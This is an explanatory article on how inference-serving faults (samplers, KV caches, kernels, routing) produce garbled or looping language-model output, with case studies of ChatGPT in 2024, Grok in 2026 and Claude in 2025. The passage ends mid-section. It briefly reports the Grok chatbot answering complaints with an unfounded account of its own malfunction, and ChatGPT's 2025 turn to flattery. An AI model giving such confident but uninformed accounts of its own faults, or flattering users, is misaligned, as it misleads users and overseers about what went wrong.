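# Inference-serving bugs as hidden causes of degenerate model output

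## How serving software turns a model's scores into text

A large language model computes a score for each possible next token (a word, part of a word or a single character) from all the text so far. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots and coding assistants all work this way, usually well, but occasionally a reply that began sensibly fills with unrelated words or characters from another alphabet, or repeats the same sentence until the server cuts it off. The fault may be in the model's weights, the serving software or the harness, though people tend to blame the model.

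A model's weights are its trained numbers, usually billions of them, and they stay the same wherever the model runs. Serving software is everything between the weights and the returned text: the inference engine that organises the work, the compiled code, the caches, the sampler that picks each token, and the routing that sends each request to a machine. The harness is the application around the model, which assembles its prompts, runs its tools and keeps its conversation history. Chat websites and coding assistants both have one.

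Degenerate output is text that no longer serves its purpose. Garbled output consists of unrelated words or stray characters, while looping output repeats the same phrase. The same faults can also produce fluent wrong answers, which are neither garbled nor looping.

### From prompt to screen

When somebody types a question into a chat application, the harness adds instructions and the earlier messages and sends everything to the serving software. The serving software formats this text with a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Each chat model learned a particular template in training. If the template is wrong or a marker is missing, the model has to continue text unlike what it was trained on, and may keep generating past the end of its answer. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined errors in two popular serving frameworks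 and found misconfigured chat templates among the causes.

The tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes twelve of 929 bugs in five engines to tokenizing. One of the twelve bugs caused llama.cpp, an engine that many people use to run models on their own computers, to split strings such as "china" in the wrong places.

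The forward pass comes next. The chips turn each token into a list of numbers and multiply it by the weights, layer after layer, and in each layer an operation called attention lets every position draw on the positions before it. Gordic's *Inside vLLM*, a guide to another widely used engine, divides this work into prefill, one pass over the whole prompt, and decode, a pass over only the newest token, which the engine repeats for every further token of the reply. An error in any of these calculations distorts everything computed after it. Liu and colleagues report that vLLM once had a faulty version of the routine that encodes the order of the tokens for attention, and that vLLM's output differed from that of the original model.

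Decode can process one token at a time because of the KV cache. In each layer, attention computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. They don't change once computed, so the engine stores them. At two bytes a number, a model with 32 layers and eight key-value heads of size 128 needs 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 32 bytes for each token, or 128 kilobytes, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens fills about 1.3 gigabytes. A wrong entry in the cache affects the rest of the reply, because every later token is computed using it. llama.cpp has also had such a bug, in which an operation shifted stored entries incorrectly.

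The forward pass ends in logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. To turn these into probabilities the software applies the softmax function, with a setting T called the temperature:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of only four tokens and the unfinished sentence "She put the kettle on the". With T at 1 the numbers come out like this:

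| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | After top-p of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 5 | 148.41 | 0.705 | 0.73 |
| hob | 4 | 54.60 | 0.259 | 0.27 |
| table | 2 | 7.39 | 0.035 | 0 |
| a Thai character | −3 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0 |

A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, while a higher one spreads it more evenly. At T = 0.5, the probability of "stove" rises to 0.88. At T = 2, it falls to 0.54, and that of the Thai character rises to about 0.01. By convention, temperature 0 means greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

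Even at T = 1 the Thai character would turn up about once in 4,200 draws, and a long reply makes thousands of draws from a vocabulary with very many such unlikely tokens. Truncation therefore removes unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.95, "stove" alone is not enough, but "stove" and "hob" together reach 0.964, so the other two are dropped. The software then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. The threshold can be much higher in practice. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's 2025 account of faults in serving its Claude models, gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical. In the example, either value would keep "table" and still exclude the Thai character.

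Top-p keeps very unlikely tokens from being drawn by chance, but it doesn't correct wrong scores. If an earlier error adds 10 to the Thai character's logit, the character's probability rises to 0.84 and top-p keeps it as the most likely token.

The order of these operations also matters, and it differs between engines. By default, llama.cpp truncates first and then applies the temperature, as Chen and Wang (2026) point out in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*. Hugging Face's Transformers library applies the temperature first. In the kettle example, with a temperature of 0.4 and a top-p of 0.9, applying the temperature first raises the probability of "stove" to 0.92, which passes the threshold on its own, so all other tokens are removed. Truncating first keeps "hob" as a candidate, with a probability of 0.076. Both programs work as designed, but the same weights and settings produce different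 text.

The software then picks one of the remaining candidates at random. It must also keep users' requests separate at this step. In one bug that Liu and colleagues describe, concurrent requests in llama.cpp shared a variable that one of its samplers uses to adjust itself, so one request's state interfered with another's.

Finally, the engine appends the chosen token to the context, converts it to text for display, and checks whether to stop because the model has produced its end marker or the reply has reached a length limit. If this check doesn't work properly, the reply continues past the point where it should have ended. The conversion to text can also fail on its own. In another llama.cpp bug, Unicode characters looked right on the command line but wrong in server mode. This kind of fault garbles the displayed text but leaves the tokens in the context correct, so it doesn't affect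 what the model generates next unless a harness sends the garbled text back in the next prompt.

### Why fast serving leaves room for silent errors

All of this would be easier to get right if speed did not matter. A plain program can run a model in high precision, one request at a time, with no cache, but no provider could afford to serve users that way. Gordic explains that decode is slowed mainly by moving data, because the chip has to fetch all the weights from memory for each new token. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, that means moving 16 gigabytes to produce one token, which is perhaps half a word. Most techniques for fast serving reduce this data movement or spread it over more tokens.

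The most direct way to reduce this traffic is to store numbers in fewer bits. A number takes 32 bits in fp32 and 16 in bf16, so bf16 halves the traffic, and fp8 halves it again, but fewer bits mean coarser rounding. Between 4 and 8, fp32 can distinguish values less than a millionth apart. bf16 moves in steps of 1/32, so logits of 5.00 and 5.01 become the same number, and a common form of fp8 moves in steps of a half. Each layer passes its rounded results to the next. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) traces the rounding error in a Qwen3 model from the keys and values in the KV cache, through attention, to the input of the following layer, with new error added along the way. The effect is usually slight, but problems arise when two parts of the program work at different precisions and rank different tokens first. At Anthropic, such a mismatch sometimes removed the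 most likely token from the draw. In the kettle example, removing "stove" would make "hob" the choice 88% of the time, which nobody would notice. But at a position where only one token makes sense, the same fault would leave only nonsensical tokens to choose from.

The engine batches requests, running many through the model together so that one pass through the weights produces a token for each. vLLM joins the requests into one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks to restrict each request's attention to its own tokens. A wrong mask would let one user's reply draw on another user's text.

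Batching can subtly change a model's output even when every mask is right. Computer arithmetic rounds after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the usual routines add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which depends on how many other people are using the service. The same prompt sent twice at temperature 0 can therefore produce different replies without any bug. This is harmless in itself, but it means engineers can't use the simplest test for a broken server, checking that the output matches exactly.

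Kernels are the compiled routines that do the calculations on the chip. Fast kernels are tuned to a particular chip, number format and batch size, so engines keep several versions of the same operation and switch among them. vLLM also records sequences of chip operations at start-up for various batch sizes and replays them later to save time. A mistake in one version may therefore appear only at certain batch sizes or on certain machines, and an engineer who tries the failing prompt by itself may never trigger it.

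vLLM divides the KV cache into blocks of 16 tokens, assigns them to requests as needed, and reclaims them when a request ends. When two prompts begin with the same text, the engine recognises the shared blocks by a computed fingerprint and reuses the stored keys and values. This saves a lot of computation but leaves a lot of room for error. If a block goes to the wrong request, or the engine reuses it before its contents are complete, attention reads keys and values left over from other text. Such errors have the most chances to occur under heavy load, when the engine reassigns blocks fastest.

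Speculative decoding can generate more than one token per forward pass of the main model. A small, fast predictor proposes several tokens, and the main model processes them all in a single pass, computing its own probabilities at each position. The software accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the main model's probability for it and q is the predictor's. If the predictor gave "hob" 0.5 and the main model gives it 0.259, the software accepts the proposal 52% of the time, so "hob" appears exactly as often as it would with the main model alone. At the first rejection, the software draws a replacement from a distribution weighted towards tokens the predictor had underrated and discards the remaining proposals. Done correctly, this changes only the speed. But the engine has to discard the rejected tokens' entries from the KV cache, and if its comparison is off by one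 position, it accepts tokens using probabilities meant for their neighbours.

None of these faults causes a crash. Gu and colleagues call them silent errors, meaning that the software returns a worse reply without any warning. Their leading example is Google's Gemma 3 running on vLLM. Some of the model's layers use only a limited window of the preceding text, and vLLM handled that window incorrectly. Accuracy on a standard test of common sense dropped by nearly 30%, though the text stayed fluent. When asked to total a food order, the model gave $29 on the reference implementation (a slower, trusted way of running the same weights) and $100 on vLLM. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found the cause. Users are more likely to report garbled output than fluent errors like this one.

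### Loops without a serving fault

Looping is harder to interpret, because correctly served models do it too. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on problems from an American school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or word-pieces appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperature. Among versions of Alibaba's Qwen trained on the output of the larger model DeepSeek-R1, the one with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of its responses and the one with 32 billion in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, and QwQ-32B, the model whose output it was trained on, in 4%.

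A serving fault would be a strange explanation for this pattern. The strongest evidence against it comes from an experiment in which the researchers took the small model's text from just before a loop began and had the teacher continue it, also with greedy decoding. The teacher did not loop, and because the context was the same, the difference came from the weights.

Pipis and colleagues suggest how imperfect learning leads to loops. Suppose the right next step in a proof should have a probability of 0.7 and a return to an earlier step 0.3. A small model that cannot distinguish the right step from four similar ones spreads the 0.7 over all five, giving each 0.14. The return is easy to learn, so it keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding then chooses the return, and does so again at the next opportunity. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in small models trained on an artificial path-finding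 task, though they concede that the task omits much of what happens in a real reasoning model. Other researchers look for the cause of repetition in repetitive training text or in copying circuits that form during training. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) finds the cause still unsettled, but all of these explanations place the tendency in the model's weights.

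Once a model starts repeating text, each repetition makes the next more likely. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, fed a model the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" several times in a row and found that the probability of each word rose quickly towards 1. Chen and Wang extended the measurement to 200 repetitions in eleven open models. By then, the typical chance that a given token would break the pattern ranged from about 1 in 400 to less than 1 in 60 million, depending on the model.

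The chance that a loop survives another round is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. For a ten-token sentence at 0.99 per token, that is 0.90, and the loop will probably end within ten rounds. At 0.9999 per token, it has a 99% chance of lasting through ten more. The sampler can make a loop harder to escape. When the repeated token's probability alone reaches the top-p threshold, the sampler discards every alternative, and the token is certain to be chosen. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages in Chen and Wang's tests ended up with no alternative left at any token, while none did without truncation. Truncation made less difference in ordinary use. When asked for structured text such as tables and lists, Qwen3-4B looped up to the length limit in 59 of 360 replies with its recommended settings, and in 53 with truncation switched off.

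Engines therefore offer repetition penalties, which lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) write that strong penalties damage formatting and fluency, while weak ones don't prevent loops. Their method penalises a token only if it would continue a repetition of earlier text. It stops many loops, but according to Chen and Wang it also lowers accuracy by between 2.5 and 14.2 points on two mathematics tests, where a sound derivation has to repeat its expressions. A badly chosen penalty can thus degrade a model's answers even when the code has no errors.

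### How one wrong token becomes a long failure

Self-strengthening loops are one example of how a model continues whatever is in its context. The context doesn't record how each token got there, so on the next pass the model processes a token that a faulty sampler inserted just as it would one it had scored highly.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped a single bit during a model's calculations and repeated the test many thousands of times, across three open models and thirteen kinds of task. The flip usually had little effect, and average accuracy fell by five points at worst. Later layers often smoothed out the error, and if the model still chose the same token, the reply generally continued as before. If the token changed, it became part of the context and the rest of the answer drifted. The fault's position in the reply mattered a great deal. In one arithmetic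 problem, faults at most steps had almost no effect, but faults at two particular steps lowered accuracy by up to 10%, probably because those steps carried a number that the later reasoning needed. The DeepSeek model in the study sometimes switched from English to Chinese partway through its output. The single flipped bits imitated hardware faults, whereas a software bug can corrupt far more numbers and do so at every step.

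Models also depend on their earlier output in longer tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over a hundred turns and replaced their earlier answers in the history with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes in the history, the worse the models did at turn 100. This held even for models with more than 200 billion weights that were nearly perfect when the history had no mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not affected. Wrong sums are less disruptive than stray characters, and models often, but not always, recover from an isolated error. Anthropic gives Claude's ability to recover as one reason its tests missed the faults of 2025.

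So a serving fault that affects a single token can lead to a thousand tokens of nonsense, even though the software may have worked correctly for every token after the first. If someone copies the broken reply into a healthy server and asks it to continue, it may well produce more nonsense. The harness can prolong the problem by sending the damaged reply back with the next message, or cause it by assembling a damaged history. In such cases, most of what the user reads is the model's own output, and the token that triggered the nonsense may look no odder than "hob" in place of "stove".

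## Word salad from ChatGPT in 2024 and Grok in 2026

On the evening of 20 February 2024, US users of OpenAI's ChatGPT began posting screenshots of answers that started normally and then became nonsensical. *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users* (Griffin, 2024) includes several examples. When a user asked what a computer is, the answer mentioned "the good work of a web of art for the country", and a recipe for sun-dried tomatoes included the instruction to "utilise as beloved". Other answers switched to Spanish, Latin, or words that only looked foreign. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes an apology to a user that began "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth". It also describes a reply from the same night that looped, recommending a jazz album and then repeating "Happy listening" more than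 a dozen times.

The trouble seemed to affect GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and Digital Trends noted that some people could use ChatGPT without any problem. Sources differ on how long it lasted. The incident log that accompanies OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) records the first notice at 23:40 Universal Time (6:40 p.m. in New York). OpenAI reported seven minutes later that it had identified the issue, and the log lists ChatGPT as back to normal at 07:14. But Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* reports that the status page marked the incident as resolved only at 11:14 a.m. New York time, nine hours later, and that complaints were still arriving in the early morning. The fault therefore lasted at least seven and a half hours and perhaps more than sixteen.

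### A stroke, a haunting or a setting

Most people who posted screenshots described the failure as an illness. One asked, "Is my GPT having a stroke?" The Daily Beast's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Went Completely Off the Rails for Hours* quotes others who thought it had "lost its mind" or gone "temporarily insane", and reports that some wondered whether it had become sentient. A programmer who wanted help with JavaScript got a long ramble containing the words "Let's keep the line as if AI in the room", and wrote that reading this at two in the morning was scary. VentureBeat (2024) repeated a comparison to the alien writing in Jeff VanderMeer's horror novel *Annihilation*. Other people joked about a robot uprising.

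A commenter on *ChatGPT having a stroke?*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, compared the text to Wernicke's aphasia, a disorder in which patients speak fluently and with mostly intact grammar but make little sense. Much of the output did read like that. The resemblance can't identify a cause, though, because a model that picks words badly and then continues from them will also produce fluent nonsense. With many millions of users, the service was bound to produce a few random phrases that night that sounded like messages, such as the one about the AI in the room.

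Some users suggested a more technical cause, that OpenAI had set the temperature too high. Popular Science could not confirm this, but the guess was closer to the truth than the others.

### What "slightly wrong numbers" can mean

In four short paragraphs, OpenAI said that an "optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens, and that the model "chose slightly wrong numbers". It added one more technical sentence, saying that "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations". GPUs are the chips that run the model. OpenAI did not name the optimisation, the kernels or the chips, or explain why its tests had missed the fault.

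The forum thread *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT?* opens with the question of whether ChatGPT had picked the wrong tokens or had picked the right ones and displayed the wrong words for them. The wording of OpenAI's write-up allows only the first explanation, because it places the bug in the choice of numbers, which comes before the conversion to text, although its comparison with being "lost in translation" could suggest the second. The screenshots also support the first explanation, because many answers started well and got steadily worse, as one would expect if wrong tokens were entering the context and the model was continuing from them. If only the conversion had failed, the displayed text would probably have been nonsense from its first word.

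Taken literally, OpenAI's account points to the sampler. The sampler is also made of kernels, which sort the candidate tokens, add up their probabilities and return the ID number of the token drawn. If one of these kernels returned a number that was too high by one, the result would usually be an unrelated word, because the numbers in vocabularies like GPT-4's largely follow the order in which the tokenizer learned its tokens, not their meaning. An error at every token would produce fragments without any grammar, but if only one token in fifty were wrong, the model would generate later text to fit the wrong words, and the answer would drift.

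The other possibility is that the logits were already wrong when they reached the sampler. Gizmodo paraphrased OpenAI as locating the bug where the model chooses "these probabilities", which comes closer to this reading than OpenAI's own words do. One simple way to spoil logits is to divide them by the wrong number. In the kettle example, where "stove", "hob", "table" and a Thai character had logits of 5, 4, 2 and −3, dividing everything by 4 gives these probabilities:

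| Next token | Correct probability | After the wrong division |
|---|---|---|
| stove | 0.705 | 0.42 |
| hob | 0.259 | 0.33 |
| table | 0.035 | 0.20 |
| a Thai character | 0.0002 | 0.06 |

The Thai character now appears about once in 18 draws. Top-p sampling at 0.95 no longer removes it, because the other three tokens' probabilities add up to only 0.943. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, and flattening the scores makes all of them more likely. The flattening has exactly the same effect as a temperature of 4, although nobody has changed the temperature setting.

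Flattened scores would explain the style of the 2024 text fairly well. Verbs were mostly in the right places, but the word choices were far-fetched. One user complained that a summary read as if somebody had thrown a thesaurus at it. The software normally divides the scores by the temperature during sampling, so a kernel that got this division wrong would fit both the style and OpenAI's literal wording. This is still a guess. Commenters on Language Log made similar guesses, including calculations at too low a precision and a wrong divisor after a change in the number of GPUs. Both are compatible with OpenAI's text, but it doesn't confirm them.

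"Certain GPU configurations" may refer to the type of chip, the number of chips that share a model, or how engineers set them up. Any of these would explain why some users had no trouble. An older bug report about Microsoft's DeepSpeed library describes a fault that depended on the chip. In Lightrun's copy of the report, *deepspeed-inference seems not working correctly with torch.half on Pascal GPU*, a user ran a small open model with 16-bit numbers on a Tesla P40 and got strings of disconnected words. The same script worked on a Tesla T4. Pramodith B (2026), in *Kernel Swapping Affects Model Performance*, explains that kernel libraries test their routines' output against a reference. Such a test can pass on one kind of chip and miss the fault on another.

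Nobody outside OpenAI could check its account, but the company had the logs and reported that the symptoms stopped after it repaired the software. That is good evidence that GPT-4's weights were sound throughout.

### Grok Lite, August 2026

Two and a half years later, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI, after SpaceX bought it in February 2026), posted very similar screenshots. From 19 August 2026, some people using Grok on its own website received strings of unrelated words. *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (McKay, 2026) gives examples from TechCrunch, which broke the story, and from Reddit. A request for a PDF produced several paragraphs that began "match it without and your they and two for planets". The one-word prompt "balls" produced "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". Another answer opened with the one-word sentence "skin."

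One user also found that the source links under Grok's answers led to sites about reinforcement learning research. A garbled web address normally leads nowhere, so working links to the wrong sites look more like the result of a search that returned irrelevant pages, perhaps because the search terms were garbled too. The wrong links may also have been unrelated to the garbled text.

The early complaints concerned Grok Lite. According to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026), no similar reports came from people using Grok inside the social network X. Some users still got gibberish after refreshing the page. TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault.

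Replying to a user's complaint, the @grok account on X called the "pure word salad" a "rare temporary generation glitch". It said that the official status page showed no incidents and that a fresh chat or a second attempt "usually clears" the problem. The American Bazaar reported this as a company statement. Begeek's *Grok déraille chez certains utilisateurs et génère du charabia* (2026) also attributed the description of a rare and temporary bug to xAI. The story then reached a public database of AI incidents. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), xAI acknowledged a temporary bug that "has since been resolved".

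The chatbot probably wrote the August reply itself, so the reply does not show that the company acknowledged anything. Users on X question the chatbot by tagging @grok, and it writes the replies that appear under that name. When people criticised its antisemitic posts in July 2025, Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) described the answers as the bot defending itself. McKay read the August reply in the same way and compared asking a chatbot about its own malfunction to "asking a dog to do math". An employee could have typed the reply, but it looks automatic because it answers a single complaint, cites a public web page and adds generic advice. A language model has no information about faults in the machines that run it unless somebody supplies their logs, so "generation glitch" only restates the symptom.

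After a data-centre failure on 3 September, xAI apologised from its @SpaceXAI account and listed a "models outage" on its status page, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). It seems to have posted neither an apology nor a status notice about the gibberish. The company reportedly did not answer TechCrunch's questions, and no later explanation from it has come to light. The claim that the problem is over rests on the chatbot's reply and on the complaints dying away.

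### What the symptoms can show

The loss of grammar is the best clue to the cause in the Grok case. Language models learn grammar early, and it is one of the last abilities they lose. Even a casual check before release would catch a new version that answered a one-word message with "horse choose batch". A bad instruction in the prompt can make a model rude, evasive or prone to returning to one subject, but the model will normally still write sentences.

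The samples also differ from ChatGPT's in sentence structure. ChatGPT's nonsense kept much of it, as in an answer printed by 404 Media that began "This is by the work of service and any medical today". Grok's had almost none, though it consisted of ordinary English words. An even draw from the whole vocabulary would have included word fragments, pieces of code and other alphabets. It seems more likely that the software picked words based partly on how common they are and hardly at all on what came before them. That could happen if attention or the KV cache failed to supply the context while the last layers went on working. The faulty P40 chip produced similar text, a run of "it", "a", "and" and "one". But this reasoning rests on a handful of lines that people posted because they were funny, and samplers can fail in ways other than drawing evenly from the vocabulary.

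The reports don't make clear what Grok Lite is, so it is hard to judge how much the restriction of the problem to Grok Lite proves. Business Today's *xAI makes Grok affordable with new SuperGrok Lite plan* (2026) describes a cheap subscription that the company introduced in March 2026. If the affected users were on that plan and shared a model with everyone else, the same weights were working properly elsewhere, and the fault lay in the servers or the harness. If Grok Lite is a smaller model with its own weights, a fault in those weights would also have affected only Grok Lite.

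Sudden onset is weaker evidence of a serving bug than it seems, because companies also change weights and prompts overnight. ChatGPT became absurdly flattering within days in 2025, which Stokel-Walker's *How an embarrassing U-turn exposed a concerning truth about ChatGPT* traces to an updated model that OpenAI withdrew. Earlier that year, Grok abruptly began to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that an xAI cofounder told users an employee had edited the prompt. August 2026 also had a possible trigger, since SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) is dated a week before the gibberish. However, the new model went first to programming tools, and nothing connects it to Grok Lite. Even if the launch was the trigger, the cause could have been a disruption to the servers rather than a change in the weights.

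Failed attempts to fix or reproduce the fault are also hard to interpret. Refreshing a page reloads the conversation with its history intact, so a healthy server might well continue the nonsense already in the context. TechCrunch got normal answers, which could mean that the fault affected only a few machines, that it had ended, or that it depended on the account. A 404 Media reporter who tried ChatGPT on the morning after the 2024 incident also saw nothing wrong.

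Outsiders can sometimes work out a cause from the output alone. In May 2025 Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated answers, and Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that somebody was probably adding text on the subject to every prompt. xAI soon confirmed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Guzdial could infer this because the answers repeated the content of the instruction. Random words don't contain this kind of evidence, and a broken kernel, a damaged copy of the weights and a misdirected cache can all produce them.

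A serving fault is still the most likely explanation for Grok's word salad, mainly because of the grammar, but this is unproven. ChatGPT's failure in 2024 shows that such faults occur in large commercial services. Apart from the company's own logs, the most useful evidence would have been a comparison of responses to the same prompt, sent during the fault to both Grok Lite and the same model by another route, but nobody seems to have published one.

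## Three bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025

On 17 September 2025, Anthropic published a postmortem of three serving bugs that had made its Claude models worse over the previous six weeks. The postmortem is much fuller than OpenAI's four-paragraph explanation of ChatGPT's word salad, and nobody has explained Grok's. Anthropic gave dates and affected models for all three bugs, error rates for one, and a long technical explanation of another.

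Users had complained since early August that Claude's answers were getting worse. Users of every popular chatbot make this complaint, and they are often wrong. In April 2024, after similar complaints about Claude 3, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging model file and ran "exactly the same software", and that he saw nowhere that "drift could happen". Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduced the reply.

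Clinton's argument is sound for the weights, and Anthropic blames infrastructure alone for the trouble in 2025. But by then the software running Claude varied. Anthropic used three kinds of chip, from Google, Nvidia and Amazon, and each needed its own optimised code. Customers could also reach the models through Anthropic's own apps and API (the interface through which other programs send requests), Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's Vertex AI. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) includes a comment from Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who wondered whether so much flexibility was worth the downsides for users.

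The faults overlapped in time and in the models they affected. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic's large, medium and small models.

| Fault | Models | Began | Fix or rollback | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September | Worse answers |
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) | Foreign characters, broken code |
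| Faulty top-k | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) | Likeliest token missing from the draw |

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by giving them a weaker model at busy times. The company denied this, writing that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

### Short requests on long-context servers

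In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a context window (the most text a model can take into account at once) of one million tokens, and had configured separate servers for it. From 5 August, its routing software mistakenly sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to the load balancing, which spreads requests over the available machines, and inadvertently sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

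About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A low error rate can affect this many people because each person sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user who sent 45 requests would have a chance of 1 − 0.992⁴⁵, or about 30%, of having at least one misrouted.

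Anthropic's routing is "sticky", so the requests were not independent. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up requests would probably go there too. Sticky routing is a sensible design, since a server that has already processed a conversation may still hold its KV cache, but here it concentrated the poor answers among fewer users. One programmer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague with the same subscription noticed nothing.

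The fault was much rarer on other companies' platforms. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Companies seldom publish such figures, so these are useful for estimating how often serving software causes bad output. Because the rates differed, a customer's experience could depend on where they had bought access to the model.

Anthropic does not explain why a server set up for long texts would answer short requests badly. One possible reason is a known side effect of extending a model's context window, which is lower accuracy on short texts. Attention depends on each token's position, and a model learns to use positions only up to the length of its training texts. A method called YaRN rescales the positions so that the model can handle longer texts. In *Clarifications on how to use YaRN*, a Hugging Face discussion, a member of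 Alibaba's Qwen team writes that extending a Qwen model's window fourfold, to 128,000 tokens, may reduce accuracy on shorter texts.

If Anthropic's long-context servers used a comparable setting, short requests would have got slightly worse answers even with every kernel working as designed. Nothing public confirms this. The servers could also have run a separately trained version of Sonnet 4, so that misrouted requests went to a model with different weights. Anthropic does not say how much worse the answers were, so the 16% is the share of requests that were misrouted, not the share that got a bad reply.

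Engineers fixed the routing on 4 September. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, and Bedrock by 18 September, a day after the postmortem came out.

### Thai characters in English answers

The output corruption was easier to recognise. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to the servers that ran its API on TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed up generation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. A few people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some of Claude's code contained obvious syntax errors. Top-p sampling could not filter these tokens out, just as it could not remove the Thai character in the kettle example once that character's logit was wrong.

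Anthropic's example of a stray insertion is สวัสดี, Thai for "hello", which is a complete and correctly spelled word. If Claude's tokenizer splits it into several tokens, the bug may have inserted only the beginning and the model may have supplied the rest. That would fit with how models continue from a wrong token, but Anthropic may simply have picked a clean example.

Claude's replies do not seem to have become incoherent as ChatGPT's did in 2024. Anthropic describes the high probabilities as occasional, and a model that meets one foreign word in an otherwise sensible English text will usually go back to English. Code is more easily damaged, because a single stray character can stop a program from running. It can also break a tool call, the strictly formatted text a model uses to open a file or run a command through its harness.

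Tool calls were among the first things to go wrong. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison quotes a notice in which Anthropic warned of "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling in Claude Code". Anthropic dated the problem in Opus 4.1 from 17:30 Universal Time on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August and attributed it to a new version of the inference stack, the software that serves the model. It had already rolled back the update for Opus 4.1 and was doing the same for Opus 4. Willison thought the admission notable because complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded.

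The dates and models match those the postmortem later gave for the output corruption. But Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output until 2 September, the day Anthropic says it identified the issue. It therefore looks as if engineers removed the new software from the two Opus models because the symptoms had appeared there, before they knew what was wrong with it or that Sonnet 4 had the same problem.

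Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test is easy to apply because good answers to English questions rarely contain Thai characters, for example. It would not detect a fault that raised the probability of the wrong English word.

### How the likeliest token disappeared

The top-k fault takes longest to explain, because one mistake had been hiding another. It began with rounding.

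Google's XLA compiler translates programs into instructions for TPUs. Anthropic's program computed next-token probabilities in bf16, but the part of a TPU that does this kind of arithmetic works in fp32, so rounding every intermediate result to bf16 takes extra time. The compiler setting `xla_allow_excess_precision`, which is on by default, lets XLA skip the rounding. This normally makes the program faster and its results more exact, but it can cause errors when two operations depend on the same number and XLA skips the rounding for only one of them.

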